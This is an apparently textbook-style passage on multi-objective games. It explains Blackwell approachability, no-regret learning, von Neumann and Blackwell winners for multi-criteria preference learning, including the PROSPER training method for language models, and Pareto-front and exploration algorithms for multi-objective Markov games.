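Blackwell's 1956 paper showed that a player can recover the lost guarantee by playing the game many times and responding to what has happened so far. If $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the payoff vector in round $t$, a target set $S$ is *approachable* when the player has a strategy that ensures

$$\text{dist}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{u}_t,\ S\Big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty,$$

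however the opponent plays. The theorem covers target sets that are closed (they include their own boundary) and convex. Such a set is approachable exactly when the player could answer every announced lottery with one whose average payoff vector lies in the set. The guessing game meets this condition, so over many rounds the robot can bring both average regrets down to zero or below.

The minimax theorem helps show why the condition is enough. For any straight line (or plane, with more objectives) that has the whole target set on one side, a payoff vector's distance beyond the line is a single number, so the theorem applies to it. The player can answer every lottery the opponent announces with a result in the target set, and therefore on the target set's side of the line. By the theorem, the player then has a single lottery that keeps the average result on that side whatever the opponent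 does. The player can use different lines in different rounds.

If the condition fails, the opponent has a lottery to which the player has no acceptable answer, and can keep the average away from the target by repeating it. Blackwell called such a target set *excludable*. Every closed convex set is therefore either approachable or excludable, but other sets may be neither. *A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games* (Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues, 1995) describes Blackwell's example, where the target is two separate line segments. After any number of rounds, the player can still get the average into one of the segments at some later round, but the opponent can always drive it out again.

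Repeating a game doesn't always improve the one-shot guarantee. The robot still cannot guarantee more than 1.5 on both speed and safety, because traffic may be heavy on every trip. In the guessing game, by contrast, light traffic can raise only one regret and heavy traffic only the other, so the opponent cannot keep raising both.

### The algorithm

The proof comes with a method for approaching the target. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, set it out as a loop:

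1. Compute the average $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ of the payoff vectors so far. If it lies in the target set, play anything.
2. Otherwise, find the point $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ of the target set nearest to $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$. This is the *projection* of the average onto the set.
3. Draw the line through $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ at right angles to the direction from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ to $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$. Play a lottery whose average result lies on the target's side of the line, or on the line itself, whatever the opponent does.
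4. Observe the new payoff vector and repeat.

Finding the lottery in step 3 means solving an ordinary zero-sum game with single-number payoffs, which a linear program can do.

The distance $d_t$ between the average and the target after $t$ rounds shrinks because the new payoff doesn't push the average further out. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

$$t^2 d_t^2 \ \le\ (t-1)^2 d_{t-1}^2 + \|\mathbf{u}_t-\boldsymbol{\pi}\|^2 + 2(t-1)\,(\bar{\mathbf{u}}_{t-1}-\boldsymbol{\pi})\cdot(\mathbf{u}_t-\boldsymbol{\pi}).$$

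Step 3 ensures that the last term is never positive on average. If no payoff vector is longer than $L$ and the target contains the zero vector, the middle term is at most $4L^2$. Adding up $T$ rounds then gives the bound that Lee and colleagues state:

$$d_T \le \frac{2L}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

When the player draws actions at random, this bounds the typical (root-mean-square) distance. The distance in a single run can exceed the bound, but Blackwell proved that the distance still goes to zero with probability 1.

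In the guessing game $L=1$, so the bound is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) describes this rate as optimal. The guessing game shows why. If a fair coin decides traffic, every way of guessing is right half the time on average, but one of the two fixed guesses will have done better by luck. The better guess's expected lead per round is about $0.4/\sqrt{T}$, and no strategy can remove it.

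### Five rounds of the guessing game

For this target, projecting the average means replacing each positive regret with zero. Under the safe lottery, the robot guesses Light or Heavy with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If only one guess has positive regret, the robot makes that guess with certainty.

| Round | Chance of guessing Light | Guess | Traffic | Payoff vector | Average so far | Distance to target |
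|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | Light | Heavy | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Heavy | Light | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Light | Light | (0, −1) | (1/3, 0) | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | Light | Heavy | (0, 1) | (1/4, 1/4) | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1/2 | Heavy | Heavy | (−1, 0) | (0, 1/5) | 0.2 |

After round 1 the robot has positive regret for not guessing Heavy, so it guesses Heavy in round 2 and is wrong again. The regrets for the two guesses are now equal, so it tosses a coin. By round 5 it has been right twice, while always guessing Heavy would have been right three times, so its average regret is 1/5.

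An opponent who knew the algorithm could predict the guesses in rounds 2 and 4 and make them wrong, as happens here, but the guarantee still holds. In round 2, the wrong guess of Heavy raises the regret for Light from zero and leaves the regret for Heavy unchanged. Forcing wrong guesses this way can only balance the two regrets, and once they are balanced, the robot guesses by coin toss, which the opponent can't predict.

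### The link with no-regret learning

A *no-regret* algorithm has a long-run average score at least as good as that of the best fixed action in hindsight. In the guessing game, this is equivalent to approaching the target. With more actions, we add an objective for each action's regret. Abernethy and colleagues recount that James Hannan published the first no-regret algorithm in 1956, and that Blackwell pointed out that year that his own theorem produces one with essentially the same guarantee.

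Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that any no-regret algorithm for problems with linear costs can be turned into a method for approaching a convex target. In each round, the algorithm chooses weights for the objectives, with the goal of making the weighted payoffs miss the target by as much as possible. The player responds with the lottery that is safe for those weights, so on average the payoffs do not miss the target under the chosen weights. Because a no-regret algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed choice, no fixed weights could produce a large miss either, so the average payoff must be close to the target.

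*An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (Shimkin, 2015) gives a more direct conversion and shows that Blackwell's original algorithm is a special case of it. These conversions are useful because improvements in one field carry over to the other. Abernethy and colleagues used theirs to speed up calibrated forecasting, where the probabilities must match how often events happen, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Lee and colleagues used theirs to derive no-regret algorithms that don't require the number of rounds or the size of the payoffs in advance.

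### Limits of the guarantee

Under approachability, any single round can still be as bad as the game allows, so the guarantee suits an owner who follows SER, not one who follows ESR. The guarantee can also be slow to tighten. Bringing the bound in the guessing game down to 0.01 takes 40,000 rounds, or more than a century at one guess a day.

Someone also has to choose the target set. In the robot's case, "at least 1.5 on both objectives" and "at least 1 on speed and 2.3 on safety" are both approachable, and the theorem can't be used to choose between them. A target that is too demanding comes with no guarantee, and one that is too easy may lead to a poor strategy, because the algorithm allows any action once the average is inside the target.

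The no-regret target can seem reasonable yet demand little. If traffic alternates daily between light and heavy, always guessing the same one is right half the time. A robot that is also right half the time has no regret, although anyone who noticed the pattern would be right every day. Regret also treats the opponent's moves as fixed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect have no regret, since neither would have scored more by cooperating against the same moves.

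The theorem's assumptions also fail for neural networks. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, reviews proposals to treat the training of language models on human feedback as a game with payoff vectors, with the Pareto front as the target. Paxton notes that Blackwell's theorem needs a convex target and exact best responses. Developers instead adjust a network whose behaviour is not a convex function of its parameters, using a learned estimate of value. The convergence result therefore doesn't carry over directly, and widely used training methods are not approachability algorithms. Paxton lists non-convex targets, such as Pareto fronts, as an open problem.

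A developer could avoid the problem of the target's shape by setting a minimum level for each objective, since the vectors that meet all the minimums form a convex set. The need for exact responses is harder to avoid, although the proof tolerates small errors. If the average result in step 3 never lands more than $\delta$ beyond the line, the average payoff still comes within $\delta + 2L/\sqrt{T}$ of the target. But the bound $\delta$ must hold for everything the opponent might do, and testing a trained network on a sample of opponents does not establish that.

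## Combining comparisons made on several criteria

The methods described so far start from numerical scores. People often struggle to put a number on how comfortable a drive was, but can easily say which of two drives was more comfortable. Developers of language models also collect comparisons. They show a person, or an AI model acting as a judge, two replies to the same request and ask which is better, either overall or on one criterion at a time. In the second case, each criterion is an objective with comparisons instead of scores.

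### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose three people run the delivery company and vote on the robot's route. One cares only about speed and ranks the motorway first, then the ring road, then the town centre. Another cares only about safety and ranks the ring road first, then the town centre, then the motorway. The last cares only about fuel and ranks the town centre first, then the motorway, then the ring road. Each entry in the table is the share of the three who prefer the row's route to the column's. The entry is one half where a route is compared with itself.

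| | Motorway | Ring road | Town centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motorway** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Ring road** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Town centre** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A majority prefers the motorway to the ring road, the ring road to the town centre, and the town centre to the motorway. The group's preferences are *cyclic*, although each person's ranking is consistent. No set of scores can reproduce these votes, because the motorway would have to score both higher and lower than the town centre.

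A single owner who always preferred the route that won on most criteria would have the same cyclic preferences. A weighted sum of numerical scores can't produce a cycle, because it gives each route one number. Zhang and colleagues point out that cycles can also appear on a single criterion when the judge's rankings are inconsistent.

### The von Neumann winner

One way to choose from such a table is to treat it as a game. Two players each name a route, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's route. The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. It is also symmetric, so neither player has an advantage. By the minimax theorem, some lottery over routes therefore has an average payoff of at least 1/2 against every route. This lottery is a *von Neumann winner*, a name Dudík and colleagues introduced in 2015. Social choice theorists had already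 studied the idea as the "maximal lottery".

In the example, the von Neumann winner chooses each route with probability 1/3. Against the motorway it wins (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 of the time, and the same holds for the other two routes. At least one von Neumann winner always exists, but this example has no *Condorcet winner*, a single option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

This calculation assumes that a lottery's chance of beating an option is the average of its component options' chances. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, question that assumption with an illustrative example about a self-driving car. One driving policy is designed for comfort and another for speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfort policy overall. Under the assumption, an even mix of the two would win (50% + 40%)/2 = 45% of comparisons with the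 comfort policy, so it would lose to that policy. Yet in the example a majority prefers the mix to either policy.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this happens because people care about both criteria. The comfort policy does badly on speed and the speed policy does badly on comfort, while the mix is acceptable on both. Someone who judges the mix as a whole, as under SER, may value that balance. The overall votes alone cannot show this, so Bhatia and colleagues propose asking people to compare the policies on each criterion. They keep the averaging assumption for each criterion but drop it for the overall preference.

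### The Blackwell winner

Each criterion has its own table of comparisons. Let $\mathbf{P}(\pi,\pi')$ be the list of probabilities that lottery $\pi$ beats lottery $\pi'$, with one entry per criterion. Ideally, some lottery would win at least half the time on every criterion, but there may be no such lottery when the criteria conflict.

Bhatia and colleagues therefore borrow Blackwell's target set, which here contains the acceptable lists of winning probabilities. In the driving example, the target might be at least 40% on both comfort and speed, or at least 30% on each with a total of at least 90%. Blackwell's player approaches a target by repeating the game, but people choosing a driving policy usually choose once. The *Blackwell winner* is the lottery whose largest possible miss is smallest:

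$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \text{dist}\big(\mathbf{P}(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big),$$

where $S$ is the target set. With one criterion and a target of at least one half, this is the von Neumann winner. If the target set is convex, the worst opponent is always a single option, and finding the Blackwell winner is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve.

Any weighted combination of the criteria corresponds to some target set. For weights $w$, the target set contains every list whose weighted average is at least one half. But some target sets correspond to no weighted combination, as Bhatia and colleagues prove with an example that fits the delivery robot. Suppose everyone agrees that Fast is quicker than Careful and that Careful is safer than Fast. The target is to win at least half of the comparisons on each criterion, and the distance from the target is the larger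 of the two shortfalls. If the robot drives Fast with probability $p$ and Careful otherwise, its chances of winning are as follows.

| Opponent | Wins on speed | Wins on safety | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Fast | $p/2$ | $1-p/2$ | $(1-p)/2$ |
| Always Careful | $(1+p)/2$ | $(1-p)/2$ | $p/2$ |

The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest at $p=1/2$, where it is 1/4, so the even lottery is the unique Blackwell winner. As when the robot had numerical scores, no weights single out this lottery, because it wins only at equal weights, where every lottery ties.

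Comparisons don't depend on units, since measuring speed differently does not change which policy is quicker. But they discard the size of a difference. Suppose the robot can also drive Moderate, which everyone agrees falls between Fast and Careful on both speed and safety. The even lottery over Fast and Careful is still the unique Blackwell winner. To keep the shortfall against Fast down to 1/4, the robot must drive Fast at least half the time, and to do the same against Careful, it must drive Careful at least half the time, so it can never drive Moderate. This is true even if Moderate is almost as fast as Fast and almost as safe as Careful. In practice, people tend to disagree more when two options are close, so vote shares give some information about the size of a difference, but unanimous votes give none.

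### The number of comparisons needed

The winning probabilities have to come from data. The simplest method is to fill in each table with the observed shares and compute the Blackwell winner from those. Bhatia and colleagues show that, with $d$ options and $k$ criteria, the number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case miss is roughly

$$\frac{d^2 k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

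ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Here each comparison is between two randomly chosen options on one randomly chosen criterion, and distance is again the largest shortfall on any criterion. For five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 12,500. Doubling the number of options quadruples the number of comparisons, and so does halving the error. For the target of at least one half on every criterion, they also prove that no method can do much better once there are enough comparisons.

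### A study of driving policies

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cars. They built five driving policies, labelled A to E, and recorded each on an empty road, a road with cones and a road with other cars. In the first phase, 50 people recruited online compared all ten pairs of policies. For each pair, they said which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would choose for a journey.

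Policy C was the overall von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights that Bhatia and colleagues tried, including weights based on how important participants said each criterion was. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets they had fixed before collecting the data. The first set required a high score on collision risk, and its winner was a lottery called R1. The second added a joint requirement on aggressiveness and collision risk, and its winner was R2, a lottery that uses policy E 65% of the time and policy C 31% of the time. The car drew a new policy from the lottery every 18 time steps, so a single drive could include several policies.

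In the second phase, 41 people compared these lotteries with the original policies. Of these, 66% preferred R2 to policy C, but only 29% preferred R1 to C. As Bhatia and colleagues report, 14 of the 41 preferred C to R2, and the chance of so few preferring C if people were evenly split is about 0.03. That is modest evidence, especially since either lottery could have supported the hypothesis. Doubling the figure to allow for the two attempts gives about 0.06. R2 also beat the other four policies, though it beat E by only 51% to 49%.

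The study's own figures give reason to doubt the method's assumption that averaging works on each criterion. Under that assumption, the first-phase results predict how each lottery should do against policy C. The table compares those predictions with the second-phase results.

| Share preferring the lottery to policy C | R1 predicted | R1 observed | R2 predicted | R2 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
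| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |

Both lotteries should have lost narrowly to C on every criterion. Instead, R2 won on four of the five, while R1 lost heavily on four and won on quickness. Samples of this size are noisy, and different people may have taken part in the two phases, but several of the gaps are large. Switching policies during a drive may create a distinct driving style, or the few recorded drives may not have been typical of the lotteries. Either way, the result is some evidence that people liked R2, but it doesn't confirm the explanation that R2 balances the criteria and that people judge lotteries on each criterion by averaging.

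Several NeurIPS reviewers of *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020) objected that the method depends on a target set that someone has to choose, with little guidance on how. The opposite results for R1 and R2 show how much this choice matters. One reviewer also noted that the criteria overlap, since a less aggressive car is likely to have a lower collision risk. Bhatia and colleagues accept that a badly chosen target could lead to unexpected behaviour, and leave open whether the choice could be automated.

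### Cyclic judgements by AI models

A table of comparisons is practical for five driving policies but not for a language model's replies, because the model can give an enormous number of different replies to each request. The usual training method instead learns a numerical reward for each reply, which assumes that the preferences contain no cycles.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on an AI judge, Qwen3-14B. They took 100 requests, each with a checklist of things a good reply should do, and had the judge compare several replies to each request. In one version, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave a single overall preference. In the other, it compared the replies on one item at a time. With enough replies per request, both versions often produced cycles and often left no Condorcet winner. Judging one item at a time made both problems less common but did not eliminate them.

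These rates depend on how many replies the judge compares, because more replies give more chances for a cycle. The item-by-item rate is also an average over items. If each item had a 10% chance of a cycle and a checklist had five independent items, 41% of requests would have a cycle on at least one item. Splitting the checklist can therefore make each judgement more consistent and still leave many requests with at least one cycle.

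### Restraining the opponent

Zhang and colleagues propose a solution that starts from the Blackwell winner with the same minimum on every criterion. If that minimum is at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the max-min strategy for winning probabilities, meaning that it maximises its lowest chance of winning over all criteria and opponents.

An unrestricted opponent can make this standard uninformative. Suppose there are ten criteria and ten replies, each of which always beats the other nine on one criterion. Any lottery must give some reply a probability of at most 1/10. If the opponent always gives that reply, the lottery wins at most 5% of the time on that reply's criterion, so every strategy looks bad. Finding the strongest opponent would also mean training a second language model to beat the first, known as adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation.

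Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the opponent for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this training. A strategy's value for a request $x$ is

$$V(\pi\mid x)=\min_k\ \min_{\pi'}\Big[P^k(\pi \succ \pi'\mid x)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big],$$

where $P^k$ is the probability of winning on criterion $k$, KL measures how far the opponent's reply probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The strategy with the highest average value over all requests is the *maximum-entropy Blackwell winner*.

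The penalty makes it possible to write down the best opponent directly. For a given criterion, it takes the reference model's replies and gives more probability to those that the current model finds hard to beat, in proportion to $\exp(-P^k(\pi\succ y')/\beta)$ for each reply $y'$. Substituting this opponent into the formula gives the value on criterion $k$:

$$V_k(\pi\mid x)=-\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(-P^k(\pi\succ y'\mid x)/\beta\big)\Big].$$

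Suppose the reference model gives two replies equally often, and the current model beats one 80% of the time and the other 40% of the time. Its average win rate is 0.6 and its worst-case win rate is 0.4. With $\beta=0.2$, the opponent gives the harder reply 88% of the time, and the value is about 0.51. The value moves towards the average as $\beta$ increases and towards the worst case as it decreases. Computing the value requires only samples from the reference model, so there is no second model to train.

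An opponent gains nothing by choosing weights for the criteria instead of a single criterion. The value is a concave function of the weights, so it reaches its minimum with all the weight on a single criterion. For each request, one can therefore compute $V_k$ for every item on the checklist and take the lowest.

### The PROSPER algorithm

PROSPER, the training method that Zhang and colleagues build on these results, repeats the following steps:

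1. For each request, sample a few replies from the current model and a few from the reference model.
2. Have the judge compare the current model's replies with the reference model's on every checklist item.
3. Estimate $V_k$ for each item and select the item with the lowest value.
4. Take one more reply from each model, $z$ and $z'$. Give each a score $g$, which is its average chance of beating the sampled reference replies on the selected item, with more weight on the replies that the current model finds hard to beat.
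5. Adjust the model so that the reply with the higher score becomes more likely relative to the other.

Step 5 is a least-squares regression. If $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\eta$ is the step size, the new model $\pi$ should come as close as possible to satisfying

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{\pi_t(z\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(z'\mid x)}{\pi_t(z'\mid x)}\right)=g(z)-g(z').$$

Training on each request thus concentrates on the model's weakest item. Once that item improves enough, training shifts to the new weakest one.

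Training a model against copies of itself works well with a single criterion, but the proof that it works relies on the minimax theorem, which fails when there are several criteria. PROSPER avoids this problem by solving for the opponent first. Zhang and colleagues prove that one of the models produced during training comes close to the best possible value if the regression is accurate and the reference model gives a reasonable probability to the replies the best model would use. The proof also assumes exact scores, but in the experiments they estimated the scores from only two replies per model.

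### Results for two language models

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They mainly compared PROSPER with RLCF, an earlier method that scores each reply on each checklist item and combines the scores using weights chosen by another language model. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. One used a single overall judgement of the checklist, and the other used the reference model as a fixed opponent.

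The table gives results on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, and AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. Another AI model, GPT-5 mini, judged the replies in both. The adjusted scores correct for judges' tendency to favour certain styles or longer replies.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B**, before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
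| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall judgement | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |
| **3B**, before training | 20.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 22.8 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, one overall judgement | 22.9 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 25.1 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 20.0 |
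| PROSPER | 26.0 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 20.9 |

PROSPER beat RLCF on every measure at both model sizes. The RLCF figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own version of the method. The 7B model that RLCF's developers released scores much higher on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, at 28.1, but still trails PROSPER by almost ten points.

The evidence for the separate parts of the method is more mixed. Using several criteria made a large difference on AlpacaEval for the 3B model but almost none for the 7B model. Replacing the fixed opponent with an adaptive one added about one point on most measures for the 3B model and between 0.6 and 4.2 points for the 7B model. The tables give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard to decide how much of the training data to keep, which may inflate PROSPER's results on that test.

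On five other tests, covering knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, PROSPER lowered the average score by just under one point at both model sizes. The 7B model's score fell most on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, dropping from 68.4 to 66.0.

None of these tests measures performance on the weakest criterion, which PROSPER is designed to improve. Zhang and colleagues did have the training judge compare the 7B models item by item on 500 new requests, and it preferred PROSPER's replies to the original model's about three-quarters of the time. But they averaged the results over the items, so a model could score well while neglecting one of them. The experiments show that AI judges rate PROSPER's replies as better, but not whether those replies are better balanced.

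### Dependence on the judge and on the worst criterion

The judge determines almost everything that PROSPER learns, and it also uses most of the computing time. Judging took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors for each pass through the data, or roughly 800 processor-hours. Generating the replies and updating the model together took fewer than 60. Zhang and colleagues chose the judge partly because it agreed relatively well with their own judgements. They averaged ten of its judgements for each pair, half with the replies in reverse order. This reduces random errors and bias towards whichever reply comes first, but it does not correct consistent mistakes about what makes a reply good.

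Focusing on the worst criterion makes such mistakes more serious. One badly judged item out of ten has a limited effect on a weighted sum, but under PROSPER it supplies the whole training signal for that request if the judge wrongly gives it the lowest value. Random errors also matter, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low by chance. If ten items all had a true value of 0.6 and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate would average about 0.45, and which item received it would be random.

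When the model cannot affect an item and every reply ties on it, the item's value is always one half. Once the other items rise above one half, PROSPER selects this one because it is the lowest. All the replies then get the same score, so the model learns nothing more from that request. With a weighted sum, the model would keep improving on the other items.

The rule also doesn't account for how important each item is, so a minor item about tone can take priority over one about accuracy. Bhatia and colleagues' more general target sets could address this by setting a higher minimum for accuracy, but PROSPER's simplification requires the same minimum for every item.

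### More opponents instead of more criteria

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) responds to cyclic preferences by adding opponents. Each model in a group is trained to produce replies that beat those of all the others, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. In practice, the opponents can be earlier versions of the model in training. Wu and colleagues argue that training against a single opponent can make a model oscillate, and that a varied group gives a steadier signal.

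Wu and colleagues prove that their method converges when one source of preferences judges all the models. Those preferences may be cyclic, but the source gives a single overall verdict, so the method does not address how to balance conflicting criteria. They also describe a version with several sources of preferences, which is closer to PROSPER's setting but has no formal guarantee.

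## Algorithms that search for balanced strategies

The contribution game is small enough to solve by hand because it has one step and two actions per player. In a Markov game, a strategy specifies what to do in every state at every step. With 20 states, 10 steps and four actions, one player has $4^{200}$ strategies even without lotteries, so no algorithm can check them one by one.

The right algorithm depends largely on when someone can say how the objectives trade off. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that people don't always know at the start how much weight to give each objective. If the objectives are goods for sale, for example, the weights may depend on market prices that change while the algorithm is running. Some people can never state their weights but can choose from a list of options, as a patient does when comparing treatments by their chance of a cure and their side effects.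 An algorithm can therefore fix the weights and solve a single-objective game, map the Pareto front for someone to choose from, or learn the game first and accept weights later.

### Fixing the weights and solving an ordinary game

Fixed weights turn each payoff vector into one number, so the game becomes a single-objective Markov game. By the weighting theorem, if all the weights are positive, every Nash equilibrium of this new game is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the original.

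If the rules of the game are known, an algorithm can find an equilibrium by working backwards. It solves the last step first, as a separate one-shot game in each state. It then adds the value of each possible next state to the payoffs of the step before, solves that step, and repeats this back to the first step.

Suppose both neighbours in the contribution game put a weight of 0.6 on money, so that each prefers to keep their money whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a second day, when each neighbour gets a harvest with a weighted score of 2 if both contributed on the first day, and nothing otherwise. Working backwards, the algorithm adds the harvest's score to the first day's, which raises the score for both contributing from 2.6 to 4.6. A neighbour who keeps their money while the other contributes still gets 3.4, so both contributing is now an equilibrium. Both keeping their money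 remains an equilibrium, and the weights don't determine which one the algorithm returns.

If the rules are unknown, the players have to learn them by playing. Lin and colleagues adapt a method called optimistic Nash value iteration. In each episode (one play of the game from start to finish), the algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of what a player could get by deviating and a pessimistic estimate of what the player gets under the current strategies. With high probability, the difference is an upper limit on the gain from deviating. The algorithm returns the strategies with the smallest limit.

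The weighted-sum methods in MOMAland train a separate strategy for each set of weights, so new weights require a new run. This is their main drawback, and Wang and colleagues criticize them for it.

### Mapping the Pareto front

Trying many sets of weights can still miss part of the front. Developers often prefer strategies without lotteries because such strategies are safer and easier to interpret. When lotteries are excluded, some efficient strategies are not optimal for any set of weights, as with Moderate in light traffic.

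Röpke's dissertation addresses this by *decomposition*, which breaks a problem with several objectives into a series of single-objective problems. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method, called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO).

IPRO starts by maximising each objective separately. For the delivery robot in light traffic, this gives Fast at (4, 0) and Careful at (0, 4), so every efficient payoff vector lies in the box from (0, 0) to (4, 4). IPRO then picks a point in the box, called the *referent*, and uses a solver to look for an efficient strategy that is strictly better than the referent on every objective. If the solver finds one, IPRO discards every point that the new strategy dominates. It also discards every point that is strictly better than the new strategy on every objective, because the new strategy would not be efficient if any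 of these points were attainable. If the solver finds nothing, IPRO discards every point that is strictly better than the referent on every objective.

The table shows this process when the robot has to stick to one driving mode. The last column gives the largest possible distance between a missing efficient vector and the nearest one found, measured on the objective where they differ most. This distance starts at 4.

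| Referent | Solver's answer | Largest possible error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Moderate, at (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (1.5, 0) | Nothing better on both objectives | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | Nothing better on both objectives | 0 |

After three queries, IPRO has found the three efficient modes and shown that there are no others. An owner who could tolerate an error of 1.5 could have stopped after the first query.

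To answer a query, the solver maximises the smallest gain over the referent on any objective, plus a small bonus for gains on all of them. This is essentially the max-min rule with the referent as zero. With the referent at (0, 0), Moderate's smallest gain is 1.5, while Fast and Careful each gain nothing on one objective. The bonus prevents the solver from returning a strategy that another one equals on speed and beats on safety, but it may also make the solver return a strategy outside the region it was supposed to search.

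The solver can be any method that handles such a problem. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) builds on IPRO to avoid computing the whole Pareto front in advance, and notes that a specialised path planner could serve as the solver.

Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO gets within any chosen tolerance $\tau$ of the full front after at most

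$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j-1)$$

queries, where $d$ is the number of objectives and $k_j$ is the width of the box on objective $j$ divided by $\tau$, rounded up. With a width of 4 and a tolerance of 0.4, each $k_j$ is 10. The limit is then 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five. Each query may mean training a new agent.

The proof assumes that the solver never misses a better strategy, which training a neural network can't ensure. If a later result contradicts an earlier answer, IPRO replays its steps from that answer, but a mistake that no later result contradicts stays in the map. In experiments, IPRO matched or outperformed methods that rely on extra assumptions about the front or the environment.

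IPRO maps the Pareto front for a single decision-maker, or for a team whose members all receive the same payoff vector. It could also map one player's front against fixed strategies of the other players, but the map would be out of date once any of those strategies changed. For example, the robot's owner would need separate maps for light and heavy traffic.

### Learning the game before choosing the weights

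With a single decision-maker, one neural network can cover many sets of weights. Siddique and colleagues train a network that takes the weights as an extra input, so the owner can supply new ones later. They combine the objectives with the generalised Gini function instead of a weighted sum, so the agent must also keep track of the rewards it has already collected. In their example, an agent has collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher, (5, 5) scores 5 by itself and (0, 10) scores only 2. But adding (5, 5) gives a total of (15, 5), which scores 7, while adding (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which scores 10, so the agent should add (0, 10).

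This approach treats the other players as part of a fixed environment. Lin and colleagues designed a two-phase algorithm for games that relies on payoff vectors and transitions between states not depending on any player's weights.

In the exploration phase, the players ignore their objectives and all receive the same reward for trying things they know little about. The reward is the larger of two measures of uncertainty, one about the payoffs and one about the next state. With the formulas that Lin and colleagues use, the uncertainty about the next state is never the smaller of the two, so the reward simplifies to

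$$\bar{r} = \min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{2SL/\max(n,1)}\Big\},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the players have tried this joint action in this state at this step, $S$ is the number of states, and $L$ is a logarithmic term. Once the reward has fallen below 1, quadrupling the number of tries halves it. A joint action also counts as valuable if it leads towards unfamiliar parts of the game.

Because the players share a reward, exploration can be planned as if one decision-maker controlled them all. The algorithm picks the joint action with the highest estimated value rather than looking for an equilibrium. Suppose two robots can enter an unexplored room only by pushing the door together. Both staying away is an equilibrium, since neither can open the door alone, so an algorithm that looked only for an equilibrium might never send them inside.

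The exploration phase produces a model of the game, with estimates of every payoff vector and the probability of each next state. In the planning phase, a user supplies weights for each player, and the algorithm applies them to the estimated payoffs and computes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. It can do this for any number of sets of weights without collecting more data.

### The number of episodes needed

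Lin and colleagues prove that the exploration phase needs about

$$T = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^4 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain from deviating that one is willing to accept. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and each payoff lies between 0 and 1 at each step. With high probability, no player can then raise their weighted score by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy, whatever weights people choose later. By the gap measure, this also makes the result an approximate weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

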